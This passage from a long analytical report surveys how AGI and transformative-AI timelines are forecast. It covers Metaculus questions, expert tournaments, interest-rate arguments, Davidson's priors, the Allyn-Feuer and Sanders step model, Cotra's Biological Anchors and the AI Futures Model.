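Tests involving exam scores and model cars don't measure economic effects, so Metaculus has separate questions about economic growth. Many use a threshold of 30 percent growth in a year, which is close to the tenfold acceleration that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used to define TAI. Growth also rose about tenfold during the industrial revolution, from about 0.1 percent a year to about 1 percent, according to rough figures from Cotra quoted in a Metaculus question.

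The most direct version is *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020). Output must exceed its highest level in any earlier year by 30 percent, so a rebound from a war or a depression doesn't count. Another question is when transformative AI will arrive. In late 2025, the median forecasts for the two questions were far apart.

| Metaculus question | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
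|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | about 1,800 |
| Transformative AI | May 2042 | April 2031 to January 2069 | 163 |
| World output 30% above any earlier year | January 2055 | December 2035 to 2123 | 114 |

(By February 2026 the median for transformative AI, on the question that Aldred and Barnett (2023) wrote, was May 2040.)

Taken at face value, the dates in the table put the first general AI system 22 years before explosive growth. Other forecasts on the same site differ. On one question, 65 forecasters put the first year of 25 percent growth about 3.4 years after AGI, with a one-in-four chance that it would come at least a year and a half before AGI. On another, 35 forecasters expected world growth of only 7.4 percent five years after AGI. On a third, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174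 forecasters gave a 58 percent chance that output would grow by 30 percent in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI.

Different definitions of AGI may explain part of this, but not the next disagreement, which is about economic growth rather than AGI. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* concerns a wager by the economist Bryan Caplan that no year before 2043 will bring 30 percent growth. In late 2024, its 37 forecasters gave him an 84 percent chance of winning, which implies a 16 percent chance of such a year. A year later, the question with the 2055 median implied a 25 percent chance by December 2035 alone. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* had a price of 45 percent for the same event before 2043. Crowd estimates of explosive growth thus range from 16 to 45 percent for nearly the same event. They come from small groups of volunteers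 or play-money traders, and nobody requires them to be consistent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Metaculus forecasters don't have to explain their forecasts, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, paid participants to debate theirs. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) describes the tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

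Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each mixed team read another team's written arguments. Most of the questions would stay open for decades, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts.

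The tournament asked about AGI in two ways. One question used a list of criteria like Metaculus's, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and strong answers to questions from many fields. Superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that such a system would exist by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The other question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave about a 75 percent chance that he would by 2100. Asking about Bostrom has the same drawback as asking about LEAP's panel, since the answer depends partly on his standards and on whether he is still alive to apply them.

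The AI experts expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters did, but the two groups disagreed more about extinction risk. The median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Months of paid discussion barely narrowed this gap, so unfamiliarity with each other's arguments probably doesn't explain it.

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. In 2026, the median forecast from superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP was 2047, 13 years earlier than 2060. However, the criteria differ, and the later date assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100.

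### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with a strong record on questions about politics and technology. In January 2023, eight of them forecast when AGI would arrive. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a person who is in the top 5 percent for general knowledge and can consult experts. The group told its members to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore edge cases.

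| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50 percent year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |
| Lowest and highest member | 20% to 40% | 44% to 75% | 67% to 93% | 2034 to 2060 |

The 2041 date is the average of the eight members' own medians. Six are between 2034 and 2039, and the other two, 2050 and 2060, make the average later.

Samotsvety also published an average date of 2164 for a 90 percent chance of AGI, which is misleading because it leaves out the two of the eight members who most doubted that AGI would arrive. Those two put the chance that AGI *ever* arrives at between 80 and 90 percent, mainly because a catastrophe might come first, so they gave no date for a 90 percent chance.

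Four months earlier, the group had answered a question much closer to TAI. Samotsvety (2022) reports forecasts for AI that causes a transformation as profound as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would. Eleven members gave this a 32 percent chance within 20 years and a 73 percent chance by 2100. Linear interpolation between the January figures for 2030 and 2050 gives AGI about a 50 percent chance by late 2042, when those 20 years end. The group attributed the increase to further thought and time spent with new AI systems, and didn't mention the change of definition. But some of the increase may come from the easier target, since a machine can pass a conversation test without causing such a transformation.

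These figures predate GPT-4, and Samotsvety points out that the forecasters' track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that the group selects for interest in AI, and that skill at predicting current events may not carry over to something radically new.

### Individuals who publish whole distributions

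Some forecasters publish their own curves and update them over time. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a post from the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks more than a dozen of them, though it notes that its shared definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later again, including Kokotajlo, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, reported slightly shorter timelines again in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

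FutureSearch's author found this pattern uncomfortable. People who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, because if they can, they should update now. But a run of updates in one direction can happen by chance, especially when everyone is reacting to the same new models.

Toby Ord's forecast in *Broad Timelines* is one of the few for TAI that an individual has published. He puts the chance of TAI within five years at about one in five, and his definition of TAI includes a doubled rate of scientific and technological progress.

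Kokotajlo's curve for top-expert AI has much the same shape as Ord's, but its median is 2030 instead of 2038.

| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI as good as top experts | 1 year | 4 years | more than 25 years |
| Ord, transformative AI | 3 years | 12 years | 100 years |

Ord's forecast waiting times are roughly three to four times as long as Kokotajlo's. Some of the difference must come from their forecasting different events, because top-expert AI could exist for a while before research anywhere ran twice as fast. The rest is disagreement about AI, and determining the size of each part would require asking both men about the same event.

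Kokotajlo is far from certain about the timing. Ord reads his curve as giving a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after, and 24 percent later than that.

### Whether disagreement calls for a broad distribution

Without trying to work out which experts are right, Ord argues that their lasting disagreement should lead everyone to spread their probability widely. Someone who holds a narrow range of dates, he says, must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see the matter more clearly, yet in a dispute between equals the other person is right about half the time. These people also come from different fields and know things that no single person is well placed to judge. He suggests that a reasonable choice would be to average the 2023 curves of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher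 with much longer timelines.

Averaging forecasts discards information. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50 percent, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had seen both should say about 84 percent. Averaging also gives a forecast based on a mistake the same weight as one that isn't.

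Some evidence suggests that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts improve accuracy. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, looked at yes-or-no questions on the site. A formula that gave more weight to forecasters with good records, then pushed the result towards 0 or 100 percent, beat the ordinary community forecast in most comparisons, but using only the best five to 30 forecasters did not. The formula's gain could be tiny. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary method, according to Metaculus.

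Such a formula would be hard to use for TAI. Nobody has a track record on questions like this, and most forecasters have read the same papers and used the same models, so treating their views as independent would count the same evidence several times. Ord's advice seems sound for someone who can't assess the arguments, but it is less convincing for someone who can and who finds that one of the forecasts depends on an error.

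The advice also works only if the experts are forecasting the same event. Averaging forecasts of when top-expert-level AI will arrive with forecasts of when growth will reach 30 percent would produce a very broad distribution, but much of the breadth would come from mixing two questions.

### What real interest rates imply

None of these forecasters loses much by being wrong. Bond traders do, and Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish tried to work out what bond prices imply about TAI, first in the essay *AGI and the EMH* (2023) and then in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what traders know.)

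Their argument starts from the way people spread spending over their lives, which economists call consumption smoothing. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 15 years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, there would be many borrowers and few lenders, and interest rates would have to rise until the two matched. The expectation of human extinction would have the same effect, because savings are no use to the dead. The standard equation is approximately

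*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the return after inflation), *ρ* is impatience, *m* is the yearly risk of death, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *m* is zero, *g* is 2 percent and *γ* is 1, then *r* is 3 percent. If everyone were sure of 30 percent growth, *r* would be 31 percent.

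Long-term real interest rates in the United States were around 1.5 percent when the essay appeared. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect TAI, whether benign or catastrophic, within the next 30 years.

How much this rules out depends on the probability. If AI has made everyone hundreds of times richer in 30 years, or has killed them, a bond that makes its only payment then will be worth almost nothing to its holder. Buyers who give those outcomes a combined probability *p* will therefore pay a fraction *p* less for the bond, which raises its yearly return by about −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

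| Chance that the payment will be nearly worthless | Rise in the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

A 10 percent chance of TAI would be almost impossible to detect in interest rates, because government deficits, central banks and ageing populations all move rates by more than a third of a point. A 50 percent chance would be easier to detect, because a total rate of 1.5 percent would then imply a rate of about −0.8 percent without TAI. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that traders in 2023 did not share a view like Ord's, but very weak evidence that they gave TAI no chance.

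Traders may also be wrong. A few investors who expect TAI can bet against long-term bonds, but they profit only if other traders come to agree with them while money still matters. If TAI arrives as a surprise, the bet pays off too late to be much use, so these investors have less incentive than usual to trade on their view and correct prices.

The link between growth and interest rates could also fail. The equation treats society as one person who gets richer. If people expect AI to take their jobs and enrich the owners of computer chips, many will save more, which pushes rates down. If AI makes it possible to buy things that nobody can buy today, such as several more decades of healthy life, an extra dollar may stay valuable even to the very rich. In either case, rates could stay low even if traders fully expected TAI.

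Share prices and investment are harder still to interpret. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a signal about AGI because investors have their own money at stake. But a company can earn an excellent return on data centres from AI that falls far short of transforming the world, so heavy spending on them is consistent with a wide range of beliefs about TAI. It's also unclear whether TAI would raise share prices, because higher expected profits would raise them while higher interest rates would lower them.

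## Estimates from base rates, multiplied steps and computing power

The probabilities discussed so far come from people's overall judgement or market prices, which don't show how anyone arrived at the number. Some researchers instead calculate a probability from stated inputs, so that critics can change an input and see how much the result changes. These inputs have included how long people have tried and failed to build AGI, the chance of each necessary step succeeding, and the computing power that AI might need.

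### Seventy failed years

AI research began as a field in 1956, and on most definitions nobody has built AGI since. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, asks how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew only about this failure and the research effort and computing power used each year. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His method deliberately ignores how capable current systems are. It produces a prior, a starting estimate that forecasters can adjust with more specific evidence.

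He begins with a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all a person knows is that the sun has risen on each of the past *n* days, the formula gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. For AGI, the repeated event is another year of failure. After 64 such years, from 1956 to 2020, the formula gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance by 2036.

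As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's version gives the very first trial a 50 percent chance, so in 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91 percent. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, 1/*N*. The chance that the next trial succeeds is then

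1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here *n* is the number of failures so far, and *v*, which Davidson calls the number of "virtual successes", measures how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 100 failures reduce the estimate to 1/200 when *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 when *v* is 10. Davidson prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

His central choice is 1/300. With *v* = 1 and one trial a year from 1956, there have been 70 failures by 2026, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370. The chance of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 369/379. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6 percent.

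The same rule reproduces the figure in Davidson's report. By 2020 there had been 64 failures and 16 years remained until 2036, so the chance was 16/379, or 4.2 percent. The 2026 figure is lower almost entirely because less time is left, since the six extra failures reduced the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
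| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The answer depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson chose by looking at comparable undertakings. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had achieved, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he cautiously gave AGI a 25 percent chance in its first 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures suggest a higher figure, since about one in 170 of those still open is solved in a given year. If two technologies have transformed work and society, that suggests an upper limit of about 1/130. Davidson considers all these arguments weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

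A first-trial probability of 1/300 means that, before any research began, AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years. That assumption leads to a low probability for the next decade. In Davidson's framework, the record of failure cannot by itself justify an estimate much below 5 percent for AGI by 2036. A forecaster who gives an estimate that low must have expected from the outset that AGI would take centuries or millennia.

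The starting date matters less. If the trials begin in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, the estimate rises from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. If they begin in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, it falls to 3.1 percent, provided that earlier years are weighted in proportion to their technological progress.

A more serious weakness is that the formula uses only the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet. It counts the six years from 2020 to 2026 as six failures, just as it would if AI had made no progress. Davidson acknowledges that many people think the most important evidence is how far AI still is from AGI, and that ignoring this makes his estimates for the next few years too high if AI is still far away. By the same logic, they could be too low if AI is close.

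A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch's summary as reposted on the forum LessWrong, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability that bears on every later trial. Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. He tested a different model, in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In that model, the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero, rises and later declines. When he gave both models the same chance of AGI within 100 years, their yearly chances after about 50 years agreed to within a factor of two. This result answers the objection about trials better than the objection about the first-trial probability, which still needs a basis.

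### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI may deserve more weight than one in which a few dozen do. Instead of counting each year as a trial, Davidson can count each 1 percent increase in the total AI research ever done. He uses percentages because his uncertainty about how much research AGI requires spans several orders of magnitude.

He treats 4.3 percent a year, the average growth rate of American research from 1930 to 2014, as normal, and estimates from the number of published papers that AI research grew by about 11 percent a year. Each year of AI research therefore contains about 2.6 times as many trials as a normal year, so the 64 years to 2020 count as 164 and the 16 years from then to 2036 count as 41. The formula gives 41/504, or about 8 percent, which is twice the estimate from calendar years. The estimate rises because the additional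 trials still to come outweigh the additional past failures. If growth stayed at 11 percent, the same calculation from 2026 would give about 5 percent for the next ten years.

Trials can also be increases in computing power, or "compute", which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Davidson counted each 1 percent increase in the compute used for the largest AI system so far as one trial. To set the first-trial probability, he needed an exchange rate between research and compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years, while the total amount of research roughly doubled. A 44-fold cut is about five and a half halvings, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

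The forecast then depends on how much compute developers will buy. GPT-3, the largest system when Davidson wrote, had cost about $4.6 million to train. He assumed that compute would become 100 times cheaper by 2036. The probability of AGI by that year was then 7 percent if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million, and 13 percent if it reached $100 billion. Other ways of setting the first-trial probability gave higher figures, partly because they ignored failures from before computers were powerful enough to have a realistic chance of producing AGI. His central estimate from compute was 15 percent.

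To combine the methods, Davidson set initial weights by intuition, giving 30 percent to each way of counting trials and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights to account for the failure to build AGI by 2020. For example, a method that had given this failure a 50 percent chance would double in weight relative to one that had given it 25 percent. The result was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100 (5 to 35 percent).

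### Whether transformative AI needs extraordinary proof

Many people respond to forecasts of TAI this century by saying that such a wild claim needs exceptionally good evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a companion to his post on PASTA, Karnofsky tried to work out how much evidence it needs. He thinks this response usually means that some simple way of looking at the question makes the claim very improbable. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain what sets the company apart from the millions that don't succeed.

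One such argument concerns Karnofsky's broader claim that this might be the most important century in history. If humans exist for between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, a century picked at random has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replied that this century isn't a random pick, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and serious work on AI is less than a century old. But he thought his claim still needed considerable support after the most general of these adjustments.

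For TAI itself, he started from Davidson's estimates and compared them with his own probabilities for something close enough to PASTA to count as transformative. The last column below shows how many times more likely the additional evidence must be if the forecast event will happen by that date than if it won't.

| By | Davidson's starting estimate | Karnofsky's forecast in 2021 | Strength of evidence needed |
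|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | over 10% | at least 1.3 to 1 |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 7 to 1 |
| 2100 | 20% | about two thirds | 8 to 1 |

Evidence of eight to one is substantial but not extraordinary. Three heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by the same ratio. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore seems right if Davidson's central estimates are a reasonable starting point. Someone who starts from Davidson's low figure of 5 percent by 2100 would need evidence of 38 to one to reach two thirds, which is much harder to find. Davidson's report is not an independent check on the views of Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was co-head of the organisation that published it.

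Karnofsky found one version of the objection persuasive for early dates. He was especially sceptical of forecasts of TAI by 2036 because the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries with no sign of a sudden acceleration.

### Ten steps and a product of 0.4 percent

Davidson's framework does not estimate how much work remains, but other forecasters list the remaining steps and estimate the chance of each. The judges of Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. In their contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued that this was far too high. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions.

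The contest defined AGI as AI that "can quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including any robot body, and required that such systems be in large-scale use by 2043. They broke this outcome into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

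| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn skills faster than humans do | 40% | not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 95% |
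| War doesn't prevent it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to 1.1 percent by 2043, and the probabilities of avoiding each of the five disruptions multiply to 38 percent. A forecaster who dismissed every political and economic danger would therefore still get only about 1 percent.

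Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten uncertain numbers is almost bound to be small. They cite their 41 percent estimate for 2100 as evidence that their framework isn't rigged to give low answers, since it can also give high ones when there is enough time. That estimate is twice Davidson's 20 percent for the same year, even though their estimate for 2043 is far below his for 2036. Davidson's method spreads the probability fairly evenly over successive trials, whereas theirs makes AGI nearly impossible until many conditions are met and fairly likely after that.

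### The cost of running a brain

The lowest figure, 16 percent for cost, depends on how much computing the human brain does, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. They estimate that today's chips are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and will improve by a factor of at most 100 within 15 years. AGI could then be cheap enough only if it needs at least 1,000 times less computation than a brain. They are 80 percent confident that the computation AGI needs is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. A bell curve of that width on a logarithmic scale gives a 17 percent chance that AGI needs at least 1,000 times less, close to their figure.

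Davidson's report uses a much lower figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the median estimate of his colleague Joe Carlsmith. If the brain does 100,000 times less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume, today's chips are already about as cost-efficient as a brain. After a hundredfold improvement in cost-efficiency, AGI could be affordable even if it needed 100 times as much computation as a brain. The same bell curve then gives AGI a 74 percent chance of being affordable, which would raise the final answer from 0.4 to 1.8 percent.

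The estimate would probably rise further, because AI that needs less computation also needs fewer chips and power stations. If the step for chips and power became certain, the estimate would be 4 percent. One disputed fact about the brain can therefore change the estimate tenfold, though it would still be well below the judges' range.

### Steps that succeed together

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI will greatly speed up engineering, and each of three inventions has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time if it does and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. Each invention then has a 48 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 11 percent. The true chance that all three arrive in time is 24 percent, because they tend to succeed or fail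 together.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this danger with an example from politics. In 2015 Nate Silver, who forecasts elections, put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 percent, because he saw six hurdles and gave him a 50 percent chance of clearing each. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably strong and should have better than even odds of clearing the sixth.

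They say they avoided this mistake. For example, they assume that a world on the way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. They also assume that some dangers would be greater, since a country that saw a rival close to AGI might be more likely to start a war.

They advise readers who think some steps are closely linked to keep the least likely one and set the others to 100 percent. If all five technical steps were fully linked, their combined chance would be 16 percent, and the total would be 6 percent after allowing for disruptions. The total would rise to 11 percent if the five ways of avoiding disruption were also fully linked with each other, and to 16 percent if all ten steps were. Correlation alone can therefore bring the estimate into the lower part of the judges' range, but only on extreme assumptions, since new regulation and a pandemic,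 for example, have little to do with each other. If only the technical steps are linked, the total stays below 10 percent unless some of the individual probabilities are also too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates may be too low because of their assumptions about timing. They expect that if AGI arrives by 2043, it will arrive near the end of the period. If the algorithms came in the early 2030s, there would be a decade left to cut costs and build factories, and less time for a war or a pandemic to intervene before AGI arrived. They also doubt that early AI would speed up the remaining steps much. They note that steam engines, electricity and computers all helped to improve themselves, but only over decades, and add that a lack of money limits research more than a lack of clever people does. A forecaster who expects AI to do much of the research on later AI should reject several of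 their numbers.

### Other routes and an easier target

A single product also leaves out any route that skips a step. Robots are necessary if AI must do nearly all valuable work, but they may not be if AI transforms the world by automating research, as PASTA would. AI systems also don't all need to learn faster than humans if developers can train one system slowly and then copy it. Removing the steps for robots and fast learning raises the product to 1.7 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept the steps general enough to cover most routes, and that they firmly assume only one technical fact, that AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips. This defence is stronger for the steps on algorithms and chips than for the step on robots, which they include because their definition of the target requires it.

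Their target is very demanding. It excludes, for example, AI as intelligent as a human that writes respected scientific papers and advises governments but costs too much to run widely. It also excludes cheap robots and AI that together do half of all human work. They expect major progress towards AGI by 2043 and allow that expensive AGI may exist by then.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the contest's wording more strictly than it requires. AI that can be trained cheaply for nearly all tasks might exist in a laboratory years before factories have produced enough chips to use it everywhere. The probabilities of their first four steps, which come closest to that capability, multiply to 2.3 percent. Their strict target therefore explains some of the gap between their estimate and the judges', but their low estimates for individual technical steps explain more. Their "less than 1 percent" is not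 a forecast of AGI in general, or of TAI by any route.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as "Biological Anchors", was probably the most influential calculation of this kind. It estimated when a developer would be able to afford enough compute to train what Cotra called a "transformative model". The date therefore refers to a capability, and any tenfold acceleration of economic growth would come later. In the Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the method and checks its inputs against later data.

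Cotra first needed a figure for the compute that training would require. Nobody knows it, so she used several comparisons with biology, called "anchors", and gave each a weight. The main anchors are estimates of the compute needed to train a model with computing power similar to the human brain's. These estimates depend on whether the model must learn from tasks that last seconds, weeks or years. Longer tasks require more compute because the model must run for longer before it gets feedback on an attempt.

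Davidson's report also gives figures based on human learning and on evolution. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, so perhaps AI could learn with a similar amount. At the other extreme, developers might have to repeat all the computation that took place in animals' nervous systems during evolution. Davidson quotes 10⁴¹ FLOP for this from a draft of Cotra's report, while Alexander gives 10⁴⁵. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

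Cotra then estimated how much compute developers would have in each future year. Three quantities determine this:

effective compute = money spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

If developers double their spending, chips perform twice as many operations per dollar, and algorithms need half as many operations for the same result, effective compute rises eightfold. The probability of a transformative model by a given year is the probability that training one requires no more effective compute than is available by then.

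A much simpler model in Davidson's report shows how this last step works. He assumes that AGI needs at least 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what a brain does in two weeks. He gives a 20 percent chance that it needs more than evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP and spreads the other 80 percent evenly over the 20 powers of ten in between. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore has a 4 percent chance of being the one that is enough. By 2020, developers had made about 2.7 of these increases without producing AGI, so 89 percent of the probability remained. With $100 million of spending and compute 100 times cheaper, they would make another 3.3 by 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 13.3/89, or 15 percent. With $100 billion of spending, it is 29 percent.

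Alexander's retrospective cites Epoch's estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, compute grows as much in six years as Davidson's low-spending case assumed it would in 16, so his cautious assumption for 2036 was out of date by about 2026. If the largest run reaches only his high-spending figure by 2036, three more tenfold increases remain. The simple model then gives AGI about a 16 percent chance in the next ten years (12/76). Counting calendar years instead gave 2.6 percent for the same decade and the same record of failure. The difference comes almost entirely from whether the forecaster thinks the passage of time or the growth of compute brings AGI closer.

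### What later data changed

Cotra's full model had a median in the early 2050s (Alexander gives 2053). It put less than 10 percent probability on dates as early as those that had become typical in forecasts by 2026. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, and Alexander guesses that she has since moved it earlier again. These dates and Karnofsky's 2021 probabilities are now mainly of historical interest, because several of Cotra's inputs turned out to be wrong.

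In 2023 Davidson published a new version of the model that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the inputs of both models with Epoch's projections and its data for 2020 to 2025. The figures below are from Alexander's account of that comparison, except for the expected growth in physical compute, which follows from the other two expected figures.

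| Growth per year | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Effective compute takes almost 11 years to grow a millionfold at the rate Cotra expected, but less than six at the estimated actual rate. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. She was fairly accurate about spending and the price of compute, although she didn't allow for training runs becoming longer.

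She based that input mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra lowered the rate because researchers could work directly on that narrow task, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains. Her adjustment was therefore in the wrong direction, but even without it her estimate would have been well below the threefold rate. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

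The anchors, which had attracted much of the ridicule, mattered less. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. A version that keeps only the anchor based on the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days, gives almost the same date as the full set.

Some critics had identified the real problem in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model looked elaborate but depended on one or two uncertain inputs, such as algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra had made the model too confident by using single values for important rates instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress would have given more probability to early dates, even if its middle value had been wrong.

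Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach because he distrusted the anchors and expected a new method to make calculations based on existing methods irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such change has happened and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed. But he thinks Yudkowsky had a sound argument for earlier dates: if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

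When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030. Alexander observes that this matches current opinion, but the match is only weak support for the date, because many forecasters base their opinions on the same growth in compute. The correction affects only how fast developers approach the compute requirement, which is still a guess. At Epoch's rate of growth, the largest training runs passed the computation of a 30-year human life by about 2021, and the figure for evolution is 10^17 times higher.

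## Estimates from measured progress and the speed-up of AI research

Cotra guessed how much compute a transformative model would need by comparing AI with brains and evolution. The AI Futures Model, built by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues, estimates a requirement from what current systems can do and how much they help the people who build them. It gives dates for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and for two milestones on the way to it:

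- An *Automated Coder* (AC) is AI so useful for coding that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than give it up.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

All three are capability milestones, so none of the dates refers to economic growth or employment.

### From effective compute to a date

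The model simulates the future step by step. Spending, chips and algorithms determine a company's effective compute, as they did in Cotra's calculation, and effective compute determines how capable its AI is. Better AI writes code faster, so researchers can run more experiments and improve algorithms sooner, which raises effective compute again. AC arrives when effective compute reaches a threshold. After that, progress depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and SAR arrives when AI is good enough at this too. Running the model many times with different inputs produces a probability distribution for each milestone.

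In August 2026 the modellers added the delay from training runs to the simulation, because a better algorithm is of little use until a company has trained a new model with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

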